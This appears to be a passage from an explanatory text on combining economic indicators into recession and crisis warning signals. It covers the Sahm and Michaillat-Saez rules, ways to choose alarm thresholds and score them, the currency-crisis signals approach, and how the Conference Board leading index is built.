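In a weighted average, one extreme indicator can offset several calm ones. On the danger scale from 0 to 1, scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20 average 0.45, and so do three scores of 0.45. A forecaster who wants to distinguish one very bad indicator from a general deterioration needs a different way to combine the scores.

### Minimum, maximum and geometric mean

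A minimum indicator equals the lowest score, so it reaches the threshold only when every indicator does. A maximum equals the highest score and reaches the threshold as soon as any indicator does. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean always lies between the minimum and the plain average, and it penalises disagreement. For scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20 it is 0.34, compared with 0.45 for three scores of 0.45, which have the same plain average. A single score of 0 makes the signal 0. The geometric mean doesn't work with z-scores, because they can be negative.

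The table applies these rules to the running example, with the original ranges and no smoothing. Bold marks the first month at or above 0.45.

| Month | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average | Middle score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.219 | 0.230 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.186 | 0.227 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
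| 5 | 0.26 | 0.373 | 0.387 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| 6 | 0.40 | **0.493** | **0.500** | **0.50** | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.463 | 0.470 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 8 | **0.52** | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The minimum is the slowest because it can't give an alarm until the claims indicator is high, but it resists freak bad readings. In the month-3 storm from the smoothing example, the maximum jumps to 1 and gives a false alarm, as the average did, while the minimum rises only to 0.20 and the geometric mean to 0.431. However, a freak good reading in any one indicator stops the minimum from giving an alarm.

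A minimum also depends heavily on the scale of whichever indicator is lowest. When the claims record includes the old crisis, the minimum never rises above 0.104 and gives no alarm in the eight months. The geometric mean gives no alarm either, but it is easier to correct. The crisis widens the claims range, which divides every claims score by five and therefore multiplies the geometric mean by 0.585 in every month. Lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.263 restores the original alarm dates.

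For two indicators, Michaillat uses a formula that covers everything between the two extremes:

signal = *δ* × minimum + (1 − *δ*) × maximum

The signal is the minimum when *δ* = 1, the maximum when *δ* = 0, and the plain average when *δ* = 0.5.

### Votes

A vote counts how many indicators have passed their own thresholds. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a majority rule, which requires more than half of the results to be positive, and a unanimity rule, which requires all of them to be.

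In the running example, the number of indicators above 0.45 reaches one in month 5, two in month 6 and three in month 8. The maximum, the middle score and the minimum trigger their alarms in those same months, because at least two of three scores are above a common threshold exactly when the middle one is.

A vote doesn't need normalisation. A score of 0.45 corresponds to 245 thousand claims, an orders index of 51 and a spread of 0.65 points, so the forecaster can write the thresholds in those units. An old crisis in the claims record then has no effect on the vote. However, a vote ignores how far each indicator is from its threshold. Claims of 240 thousand in month 6 count as a "no", just as 200 thousand would.

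Near-copies of a series distort a vote as much as they distort an average. Adding four series almost identical to claims raises the majority to four of seven and moves the alarm from month 6 to month 8. The minimum and maximum would barely change.

Indicators with different leads are also hard to combine, because an early one may have returned to normal by the time a late one moves. For example, a unanimity rule that included the yield-curve model mentioned earlier would have given no signal in August 2008, well into the Great Recession. The forecaster can keep counting each "yes" for a fixed number of months, but false ones will then also last longer.

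### Diffusion indexes

A diffusion index measures how widespread a change is. For a warning signal, it is the share of components that are worsening, and an unchanged component usually counts as half. The orders index in the example is also a diffusion index, but it counts firms whose orders are rising. If 30% of firms report rising orders, 50% no change and 20% falling orders, the index is 30 + 25 = 55.

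| Month | Claims | Orders | Spread | Share worse than a month earlier | Share worse than three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | worse | better | worse | 67% | – |
| 3 | better | worse | better | 33% | – |
| 4 | worse | better | worse | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | worse | worse | same | 83% | 100% |
| 6 | worse | worse | worse | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | better | better | same | 17% | 100% |
| 8 | worse | worse | worse | 100% | 100% |

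The monthly version is very noisy. If three indicators moved up or down at random, all three would worsen together in one month out of eight. With ten indicators this would happen about once in a thousand months, so diffusion indexes work better with many components. Measuring changes over three months also helps, and the share is then 100% from month 4 onwards.

Month 4 is earlier than any of the alarms above, but the average danger score was then only 0.317. A diffusion index doesn't measure how far the components have fallen or how bad conditions are, so an economy that slows from excellent to good can produce a reading of 100%. The Conference Board therefore combines diffusion with a measure of depth in its recession signal.

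### Error rates for independent indicators

Suppose each indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of calm periods and detects 90% of recessions, and that the indicators err independently of one another in both calm periods and recessions. We can then calculate the error rates of a vote by multiplying probabilities.

| Rule | False alarms | Detected recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0.05² = 0.25% | 0.9² = 81% |
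| Either of two | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 1 − 0.1² = 99% |
| Two of three | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725% | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% |

Requiring both indicators almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly a fifth of recessions. Accepting either one almost eliminates missed recessions but raises more false alarms. Medical testers face the same choice. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, list surveys of past COVID-19 infection that used different rules. One in Vienna required three positive tests, while one in Santiago, Chile, accepted any positive out of four.

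According to Böttcher and colleagues, the only efficient rules for combining two tests are to require both to be positive, to accept either, or to rely on one of them. None of these rules gives both fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than a single test. A third indicator makes that possible, because a majority vote can correct either kind of error by one indicator when the other two are right.

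### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet generalised this result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of the theorem, in which voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers. In the example, going from three indicators to five cuts false alarms from 0.725% to 0.12% and raises detection from 97.2% to 99.1%.

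If a majority vote decides the alarm, the indicators must be right more than half the time in recessions and in calm periods separately. High overall accuracy is not enough, because most months are calm. Suppose that recessions take up 10% of months and that an indicator detects 40% of recession months, with false alarms in 5% of calm months. It is right 89.5% of the time, but a majority of three such indicators detects only 35% of recession months, and adding more indicators lowers that share. To detect more, the forecaster would have to require fewer votes. Requiring only one "yes" out of three would detect 78% of recession months but give false alarms in 14% of calm months.

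*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research showing that much weaker voters can lower a majority's accuracy. If one indicator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the forecaster would do better to follow the best one.

### What dependence does to the figures

Economic indicators rarely err independently. A large strike can raise jobless claims and cut orders in the same month, so both give a false alarm for the same reason. If the probabilities of a "yes" from two indicators are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *c* is the covariance of their verdicts, the formulas become

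both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*

either = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂ − *c*

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a sheep disease, uses equivalent formulas. The covariance can differ between calm periods and recessions.

Suppose the indicators react to the same news and give the same signal in half of all periods, and err independently in the other half. Each indicator still has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, but the signals from any two indicators now have a correlation of 0.5 within calm periods and within recessions.

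| Rule | False alarms, independent | Detected, independent | False alarms, half shared | Detected, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 81% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 99% | 7.4% | 94.5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 97.2% | 2.9% | 93.6% |

Every rule moves towards the results of a single indicator. The rule that requires both indicators gives ten times as many false alarms, although it detects slightly more recessions. However many indicators the forecaster adds, the false alarm rate of a majority vote in this example never falls below 2.5% and its detection rate never rises above 95%, because in half of all periods the whole group is only as good as one member. Braha and de Aguiar credit Boland and colleagues with showing in 1989 that a single influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group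 is. Negative dependence has the opposite effect, because one indicator's mistake then tends to coincide with another's correct answer.

Kaniovski showed in 2010 that the correlations between pairs of indicators don't fully determine how well a vote among three or more works. With three indicators and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the two-of-three rule can have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 2.6% to 7.4%. The rate is highest when no indicator ever gives a false alarm alone, and it is then higher than the rate for a single indicator. A forecaster should therefore count how often past false alarms coincided and not rely on the correlations alone.

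Böttcher and colleagues use standard probability inequalities to derive limits on the error rates that hold even when nothing is known about the dependence between indicators. In the two-indicator example, a rule that requires both indicators to signal detects 80% to 90% of recessions, with false alarms in at most 5% of calm periods. A rule that requires only one detects at least 90%, with false alarms in 5% to 10%.

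### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule, introduced earlier, is also one half of the best-known minimum rule for recessions. In symbols, its indicator is

*U*(*t*) = *ū*(*t*) − lowest *ū* in the previous 12 months

where *ū*(*t*) is the three-month average of the unemployment rate, and the threshold is 0.5 percentage points.

*Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed the rule as a trigger for automatic payments to households early in a recession. The rule uses the change in unemployment because the normal level of unemployment shifts over time. Using the data available at the time, it would have triggered payments within three months of the start of a recession, on average, across the six recessions before 2019. Sahm acknowledges that the initial rise in unemployment poorly predicts how severe a recession will be. The indicator stood at 0.00 in October 2026, according to Sahm's *Sahm Rule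 Recession Indicator*.

The rule's threshold cannot be lowered much. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in a draft of *Has the Recession Started?*, point out that the indicator reached 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on rounding and on whether the indicator must reach the threshold or exceed it. In 1934 the indicator peaked at 4 points without a recession, but in the 1990 recession it peaked at only 1.5, so no single threshold can separate the two. Michaillat tried 4,356 ways of smoothing and scaling the unemployment rate, and none identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2025 without an error.

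### The Michaillat-Saez rule

The Michaillat-Saez rule, also called the Michez rule, adds job vacancies. Its vacancy indicator mirrors the one for unemployment:

*V*(*t*) = highest *v̄* in the past 12 months − *v̄*(*t*)

where *v̄*(*t*) is the three-month average of the vacancy rate, the number of vacancies as a percentage of the labour force. The combined signal is the lower of the two:

*x*(*t*) = minimum of *U*(*t*) and *V*(*t*)

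In this version, the 12-month comparison includes the current month, so neither indicator can be negative. Both are measured in percentage points of the labour force, so they need no normalisation.

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households. The vacancy series has three parts: an insurance company's index of newspaper job advertisements from 1929 to 1950, an adjusted index of help-wanted advertising from 1951 to 2000, and a government survey of employers since then. Each month's figures appear in the first week of the following month, and the vacancy count is revised a month later.

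The rule has two thresholds. Michaillat and Saez (2025), in the published version of *Has the Recession Started?*, set them at 0.29 and 0.81 points. Above 0.29 a recession is probable, and above 0.81 the rule treats it as certain. The draft explains the method: the lower threshold is the lowest that gives no false positives in the sample, and the upper threshold is the highest that misses no recession. Between them, the probability is

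*p* = (*x* − 0.29) ÷ (0.81 − 0.29)

as Econbrowser's *Michaillat-Saez Recession Indicator* (2025) also reports. If unemployment is 0.60 points above its low and vacancies are 0.35 points below their high, *x* is 0.35 and the probability is 12%. The formula assumes that a true threshold exists and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.29 and 0.81. It is not the share of past cases in which a recession followed.

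| | Sahm rule | Michaillat-Saez rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, percentage points | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Average delay in sample | 2.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Longest delay in sample | 7 months | 3 months |
| Period without errors | 1960–2021 | 1929–2021 |

The periods in the last row come from *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025). Both rules signalled a recession in 2024 that the NBER has not dated.

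A perfect record in sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because a threshold chosen to avoid false positives will avoid them in the same data. In a somewhat harder test in the draft, Michaillat and Saez set slightly different thresholds, 0.3 and 0.8, on data from 1960 to 2022, then applied them to 1929–59. The lower threshold detected all six recessions without a false positive, with an average delay of 2.5 months. The upper threshold failed because the indicator never reached it during the recession that began in 1937, and they had to lower it to 0.6 for the longer period. The evidence that the rule detects recessions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it measures their probability.

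Thresholds that work in one country may fail in another. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the Sahm indicator performs poorly in Japan.

### Why these two series suit a minimum

The minimum of two indicators gives earlier alarms because it is less noisy and can therefore have a lower threshold. It can never reach a given threshold before the unemployment indicator does, but in most recessions the lower threshold more than makes up for this delay. The draft finds the minimum rule slower than the Sahm rule in only one of nine recessions, that of 2008, when vacancies were slow to fall.

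The running example shows the same effect. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.45, the minimum raises an alarm in month 5, a month before the average does, and still raises none for the storm in month 3. But eight months are far too few to show that 0.25 is safe, which would take a long record of calm periods.

The lower threshold depends on the two series giving false signals at different times. Households and employers answer separate surveys, so a sampling error in one should not carry over to the other. The unemployment indicator had a blip in June 2003 that was much smaller in vacancies, and vacancies had a separate blip in July 1967. Taking the minimum of the two indicators removes most of both blips.

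There is also an economic reason to use the minimum. In a typical recession, employers cut vacancies as unemployment rises, a pattern known as the Beveridge curve. Other changes in the labour market can shift the whole curve. If it becomes harder to match workers with jobs, for example, unemployment and vacancies can rise together, and the vacancy indicator stays at zero. If matching improves and both fall, the unemployment indicator stays at zero. The minimum is zero in both cases, so neither shift produces a recession signal.

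Fanshawe and colleagues note that requiring two positive tests detects more true cases when the tests are positively correlated among people with the disease, and gives fewer false alarms when they are negatively correlated among people without it. Unemployment and vacancies are close to this ideal because they tend to give the same warning in recessions and to disagree when the Beveridge curve shifts. Two unemployment series from the same survey would agree in both situations, so their minimum would add very little.

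## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the signal

With the running example's unsmoothed average, a threshold of 0.30 raises the alarm in month 4, 0.45 in month 6 and 0.55 in month 8. But if the storm hits in month 3 and lifts the signal to 0.533, only the threshold of 0.55 avoids a false alarm. Eight months are too few to show which threshold is best. The forecaster needs a long record with both events and calm periods, and a way to score each threshold against it.

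### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a record covers 200 months and two recessions, and an alarm counts as correct if a recession starts within the next five months. The five months before each recession are then event months, and the other 190 are calm.

| | Event months | Calm months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 hits | 20 false alarms |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 170 quiet months |

Four ratios describe this result:

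hit rate, or recall = hits ÷ event months = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ calm months = 20 ÷ 190 = 10.5%

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate = 0.13

precision = hits ÷ all alarms = 8 ÷ 28 = 29%

Alarms at random would have a noise-to-signal ratio of about 1, so 0.13 looks excellent. Yet 71% of the alarms are false. Calm months outnumber event months by 19 to 1, so a tenth of the calm months is more than twice as many as four fifths of the event months. In terms of odds,

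odds of an event after an alarm = odds before the alarm ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

which here gives (10 ÷ 190) ÷ 0.13 = 0.4, or two correct alarms for every five false ones. If half of all months were event months, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 88%.

This alarm can be useful even though it is usually wrong. The chance of a recession is 29% when it sounds, compared with 5% overall, which may justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. The signal is right in 89% of months, but a forecaster who never raised an alarm would be right in 95%. This is why Jordà (2013), in *Assessing the Historical Role of Credit*, considers overall accuracy a poor measure for rare events.

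### What each criterion would choose

The next table adds invented results for four other thresholds on the same record. Bold marks the best value in each column.

| Threshold | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 190) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **10** | 60 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 14% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 35 | 0.20 | **0.72** | 20% | 0.33 |
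| 0.45 | 8 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 29% | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 38% | **0.43** |
| 0.70 | 2 | **1** | **0.03** | 0.19 | **67%** | 0.31 |

A forecaster who minimises the noise-to-signal ratio would choose a threshold of 0.70 and miss eight of the ten event months. The ratio favours very strict thresholds because a signal that almost never sounds can have a tiny false-alarm rate. Maximising the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a measure the American philosopher Charles Peirce proposed in 1884, gives a threshold of 0.40. Maximising F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), gives 0.55.

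These criteria disagree because each contains a hidden judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The alternative is to state the costs. If a missed event month costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is

*k* × misses + false alarms

With these figures, the best threshold is 0.45 when *k* is between 4 and 15, 0.40 when it is between 15 and 25, and 0.30 when it is above 25. If *k* is below one half, the best policy is never to raise an alarm.

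Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, brought stated preferences into the search for warnings of asset price booms that end badly, using data from 18 OECD countries. Their loss function is

loss = *θ* × miss rate + (1 − *θ*) × false-alarm rate

where *θ* is the weight that policymakers put on missed crises. Their measure of usefulness subtracts this loss from the smaller of *θ* and 1 − *θ*, which is the loss from ignoring the indicator and either always or never raising an alarm. With *θ* = 0.5, the threshold of 0.45 has a loss of 0.153 and a usefulness of 0.347.

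Setting *θ* to 0.5 sounds neutral but isn't. The miss rate has a denominator of 10 and the false-alarm rate one of 190, so equal weights make a missed month 19 times as costly as a false alarm. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad should set *θ* to 0.05. Jordà gives the general rule: lower the threshold as long as

rise in hit rate ÷ rise in false-alarm rate > odds against the event × (cost of a false alarm ÷ benefit of a hit)

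The odds against the event are 19 to 1 here. For a rarer event, the same costs justify a stricter threshold.

### Scoring a signal over all thresholds

A forecaster can compare signals before choosing a threshold by using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that the signal is higher in a randomly chosen event month than in a randomly chosen calm one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the five points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.93.

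The area depends only on the order of the readings, so rescaling a single series doesn't change it. Jordà uses it to test how well different series separate recessions with a financial crisis from ordinary ones, in 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2008. Growth in bank lending relative to GDP during the preceding expansion scored 0.61 over the whole period and 0.82 after the Second World War, while the current account balance scored 0.49, no better than chance. But this test assumed that a recession was coming, and Jordà found little evidence that the same kinds of series could predict when the next one would start.

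A signal can have a larger area under the ROC curve than its rival and still be worse at the thresholds a warning system would use. The area also doesn't account for how rare the event is, so it can be 0.93 even when most alarms are false at four of the five thresholds. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, therefore recommend also looking at the precision-recall curve, which leaves out months with neither an alarm nor an event.

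Lahiri and Yang tested the daily US yield spread from 1962 to 2021. At a recall of around 90%, its precision was so low that it was an unattractive predictor of recessions. They think this explains why professional forecasters make so little use of the spread despite its strong results in standard tests. They also found no sign that the spread had become less useful over the decades, as long as the threshold suited the period.

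### The signals approach to currency crises

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, built a warning system around the noise-to-signal ratio. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable*, describe the method, which has five main steps:

1. Date the crises. For each month, average the fall in the currency's value and the fall in the central bank's foreign reserves, with weights that give both parts the same variance. A crisis occurs when this average is more than three standard deviations above its mean.
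2. Calculate 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, domestic credit and share prices, mostly as changes over the past year.
3. Express each indicator's threshold as a percentile of the country's own history. At the 80th percentile, for example, credit growth gives a signal whenever it is among the country's highest 20% of readings. All countries share the percentile, but the value behind it differs.
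4. Count a signal as good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and choose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.
5. Discard any indicator whose ratio is 1 or higher.

The percentiles do the work of normalisation, since a 30% fall in share prices may be ordinary in one country and alarming in another.

Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, combined the signals into composites, using data on 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. The best single indicator of currency crises was the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are relative to foreign ones. It had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2, but it gave no signal in 73% of the months in the 24-month windows before crises. The share of crises it missed could be lower, because a single signal within the window can be enough.

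The simplest composite counts the signals. A second counts extreme signals twice, and a third counts every indicator that has given a signal in the current month or the previous eight. The fourth weights each signal by the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio *ω*:

composite = sum over all indicators giving a signal of 1 ÷ *ω*

A signal from the real exchange rate therefore adds 5 points, one from exports (*ω* = 0.4) adds 2.5, and one from capital flight (*ω* = 0.9) adds 1.1. Kaminsky turned the total into a probability by counting how often a crisis followed each range of values. The probability of a currency crisis within 24 months was 10% when the composite was below 1, 33% between 5 and 7, and 96% above 15. The probability of a banking crisis never exceeded 37%.

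Kaminsky scored these probabilities by averaging 2 × (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a crisis followed and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The results for currency crises were as follows.

| Forecast | Score before crises | Score in calm periods |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability of 29% | 1.008 | 0.173 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.979 | 0.115 |
| Number of signals | 0.965 | 0.113 |
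| Extreme signals counted twice | 0.980 | 0.114 |
| Signals in the latest nine months | 0.944 | 0.121 |
| Signals weighted by 1 ÷ *ω* | 0.862 | 0.110 |

Counting signals hardly improved on the best single indicator, while weighting them improved the score before crises by 12%. However, Kaminsky derived the weights and probabilities from the same crises used to score them, which favours the composite with the most fitted numbers.

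The weights can also be fragile. In the 200-month example, the threshold of 0.70 gives a ratio of 0.026 and so a weight of 38. One more false alarm would halve the weight to 19.

There is no strong reason to add the inverse ratios themselves. If the indicators were independent within event months and within calm months, each signal would multiply the odds of a crisis by 1 ÷ *ω*, so a composite should add the logarithms of the inverse ratios. A signal from the real exchange rate would then count about 15 times as much as one from capital flight, instead of 4.5 times. In practice, many indicators overlap, and both formulas count the shared information more than once.

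### How the approach did in 1997

Berg and Pattillo used the Asian crisis of 1997 to test the approach on new events. They set the thresholds with data for 23 countries, ending in April 1995 because someone working in April 1997 could not yet know whether a later signal would be followed by a crisis within 24 months. Eight of the original 15 indicators had ratios below 1, four fewer than in the original study.

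They then calculated Kaminsky's weighted composite for the following months and raised an alarm whenever the crisis probability exceeded 25%. The alarms covered only 25% of the months before crises. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms, and the other 63% were false. A crisis also followed 24% of the months without an alarm. These figures imply a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.6. With a cutoff of 50%, five of the six alarms were correct, but they covered only 4% of the months before crises.

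The forecasts were still better than guesses. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.54 with the ranking of countries by how badly the 1997 crisis hit them, and two rival methods did worse. The composite's alarms were informative at the 5% level on a standard test, but the test treated 460 monthly observations as independent. Many of them came from neighbouring months before the same crisis, so the evidence is weaker than the 5% level implies.

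Kaminsky's conclusion was more favourable. Her estimated probability of a currency crisis in Thailand rose from 20% in 1995 to about 100% in 1997, although the one for Indonesia barely moved. Berg and Pattillo's probabilities for both countries were below 17% in 1996. Part of the difference may come from the indicators. Kaminsky had added five, including short-term foreign debt, and explained that the Asian crisis had shown the importance of such debt. A test on 1997 is less demanding if the researcher chose the indicators knowing what happened that year.

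Kaminsky also described the composite's accuracy in 1996–97 as basically similar to that in the earlier data. That description is fair for the months before currency crises, where the score was 0.879. In calm periods, however, the score worsened from 0.110 to 0.188, while a constant forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.17.

Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, retested the system and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997–98 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists two of them, the many false alarms and the inability to predict when a crisis will occur. The search for thresholds can also keep an indicator with no predictive value in the system, because if a researcher tries many percentiles, at least one will probably have a ratio below 1 by chance.

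Composites of crisis signals are still in use. In *Predicting Financial Crises*, Hennig, Iossifov and Varghese (2023) combined signals from the growth and volatility of asset prices in 108 economies and found that rapid growth with low volatility was a good predictor of crises.

### Testing with the data of the day

Revisions can make a back-test look much better than the forecasts would have been. In 1991, the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested how well the US leading index predicted industrial production, using both the figures that forecasters had seen at the time and the revised index. The index was much less useful in the real-time test. Besides the revisions to the data, the officials who compiled the index had replaced components and adjusted weights after seeing how they performed, so the revised index benefited from knowledge of the recessions it seemed to predict.

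A new recession is an even stricter test. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) examined why their experimental index failed to forecast the sharp fall in activity in October and November 1990. They concluded that one important reason was its use of financial indicators, because monetary policy had not been particularly tight before this recession. Almost all of the 45 indicators they checked also failed. The few that gave a warning in 1990 had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, so forecasters would have had no good reason to choose them in advance.

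James Hamilton's *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (2011) covers the Great Recession, which began in January 2008. Michaillat cites three failures from Hamilton's review in addition to the yield-curve model mentioned earlier. In August 2008, a set of threshold rules for employment, industrial production and unemployment showed no recession, using data through June. Two models that estimate when the economy switches between growth and recession, one using GDP and the other using four monthly series, did not signal the recession until January 2009, the month after the NBER announced it. Hamilton suggests that combining the best features of different approaches may help.

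### Repeating every step on past data

Testing a signal on new recessions would take decades, so forecasters use pseudo-out-of-sample tests instead. They usually run the test several times, each time moving forward the date that separates the data used for fitting from the later data used for testing.

Each time, the forecaster has to repeat every choice that the data influenced, including the indicators, normalisation ranges, smoothing constants, weights and threshold. A common mistake is to choose the best indicators on the full record and re-estimate only the weights at each cut. The test then measures how well the forecaster can weight indicators that are already known to have worked.

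The dates of events need the same care. If a signal has 24 months to come true, the outcomes of signals from the last 24 months before the cut are still uncertain, which is why Berg and Pattillo ended their first sample in April 1995. Recession dates raise a similar problem because the NBER announces them months after a recession starts or ends.

A forecaster who uses these tests to choose between methods also needs new data to evaluate the one chosen. Michaillat therefore nests one test inside another. Starting in January 1978, his algorithm uses the test on the 1973–75 recession, described earlier, to find the best of 34 methods for choosing among recession rules. It then applies that method to all the data up to December 1977 and tests the selected rule on the recessions of the early 1980s. Once those recessions are over, they serve as a second test for ranking the methods, and the algorithm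 repeats the procedure through the later episodes.

The rules crossed the lower of their two thresholds before the NBER's announcement in all six recessions since 1978, by 5.2 months on average. Michaillat acknowledges that he had seen the whole history before designing the algorithm. Splitting the data cannot remove this hindsight. For example, he chose unemployment and vacancies knowing that both had moved sharply in past recessions.

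### How little a perfect record proves

Suppose a rule has detected all of 15 recessions. If its true miss rate is *m* and the recessions are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *m*)¹⁵. This falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

A rule that misses 18% of recessions would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 15 American recessions since 1929, so 18% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate of a rule with a perfect record. With eight recessions, the bound is 31%. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 recessions without a miss, which would take nearly four centuries at the American rate.

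Counting months instead of recessions makes a signal's test results look more certain than they are. The 200-month record has ten event months, but they come from only two recessions. If a signal caught both, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 78%, however many of the ten months it flagged.

These bounds apply only if the forecaster chose the rule before looking at the record. If the forecaster tries ten independent rules and keeps one with a perfect record over 15 recessions, the bound rises from 18% to about 30%. With a thousand rules, it is 48%. Anyone who reports a successful rule should also report how many others they tried, including versions with different smoothing settings or thresholds.

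Michaillat's algorithm tested 95,832 indicators, and 1,028 of them produced a rule that detected all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2025 with no false alarms. If all the indicators had been worthless, with an even and independent chance of getting each recession right, about three would have detected all 15 by luck. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the 1,028, especially since their rules also had to avoid false alarms. But all the indicators come from the same two series, so hundreds of them may succeed because of the same quirk in the record.

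The algorithm selected one of his rules in 1995 because it had made no errors on the earlier data. The rule detected the next three recessions before the NBER announced them, but then gave a false alarm during the labour market slowdown of 2023–24.

Data from other countries can add events, but these are usually not all independent. For instance, several of the currency crises in Berg and Pattillo's test belonged to the same Asian wave.

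## The Conference Board and OECD leading indexes, step by step

The US Leading Economic Index and the OECD's composite leading indicators are probably the best-known composite signals in economics. Their publishers explain how they are built, so their methods can be compared. Both publishers weight the components equally but differ on almost everything else.

### The US index in four steps

The Conference Board's index has ten monthly components, four of them from manufacturing.

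| Part of the economy | Components |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | average weekly hours; new orders for consumer goods and materials; new orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft; the new orders index from a survey by the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) |
| Labour market | initial claims for unemployment insurance, reversed |
| Housing | building permits |
| Consumers | expectations for business conditions |
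| Finance | share prices; an index of credit conditions; the ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate |

The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* works through an example in which the average working week in manufacturing falls from 41.8 hours in March to 41.4 in April.

1. Calculate each component's monthly change. Most components use a symmetric percentage change:

   change = 200 × (this month − last month) ÷ (this month + last month)

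   For weekly hours this is 200 × (−0.4) ÷ 83.2 = −0.96.

2. Multiply the change by the component's standardisation factor. The factor for hours is 0.278, so hours contribute −0.27.

3. Add up the contributions and adjust for trend. In the example the ten contributions sum to 0.09, so the other nine must have added 0.36. The trend adjustment is −0.0321, which leaves 0.06.

4. Update the index from its March level of 105.2:

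   105.2 × (200 + 0.06) ÷ (200 − 0.06) = 105.26

The symmetric formula treats rises and falls alike. In ordinary percentages, a fall from 100 to 50 is −50% and the rise back to 100 is +100%. With the symmetric formula they are −66.7 and +66.7, so the two changes cancel.

Two kinds of component enter step 2 as levels instead of changes. The Conference Board uses the yield spread as it stands and converts diffusion indexes, such as the ISM index, to z-scores. A negative spread therefore pulls the index down every month until the spread turns positive, even if it is no longer falling.

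The standardisation factors stop the most volatile components from dominating. Claims can easily move by 5% in a month, while weekly hours rarely move by even 1%. If *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of component *i*'s monthly figures from step 1, factors that equalise volatility and add up to one are

factor *i* = (1/*σ*ᵢ) ÷ sum over all components *j* of (1/*σ*ⱼ)

A component's typical contribution is its factor times *σ*ᵢ, which is the same for every component because *σ*ᵢ cancels. For example, two components with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5 have factors of 0.91 and 0.09, so each typically moves the index by 0.45 points. The components are equally weighted in this sense, whether their movements are signal or noise.

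The trend adjustment makes the leading index grow at the same average rate as the Conference Board's coincident index, which tracks current activity. Without the adjustment of −0.0321 a month, the leading index would grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster.

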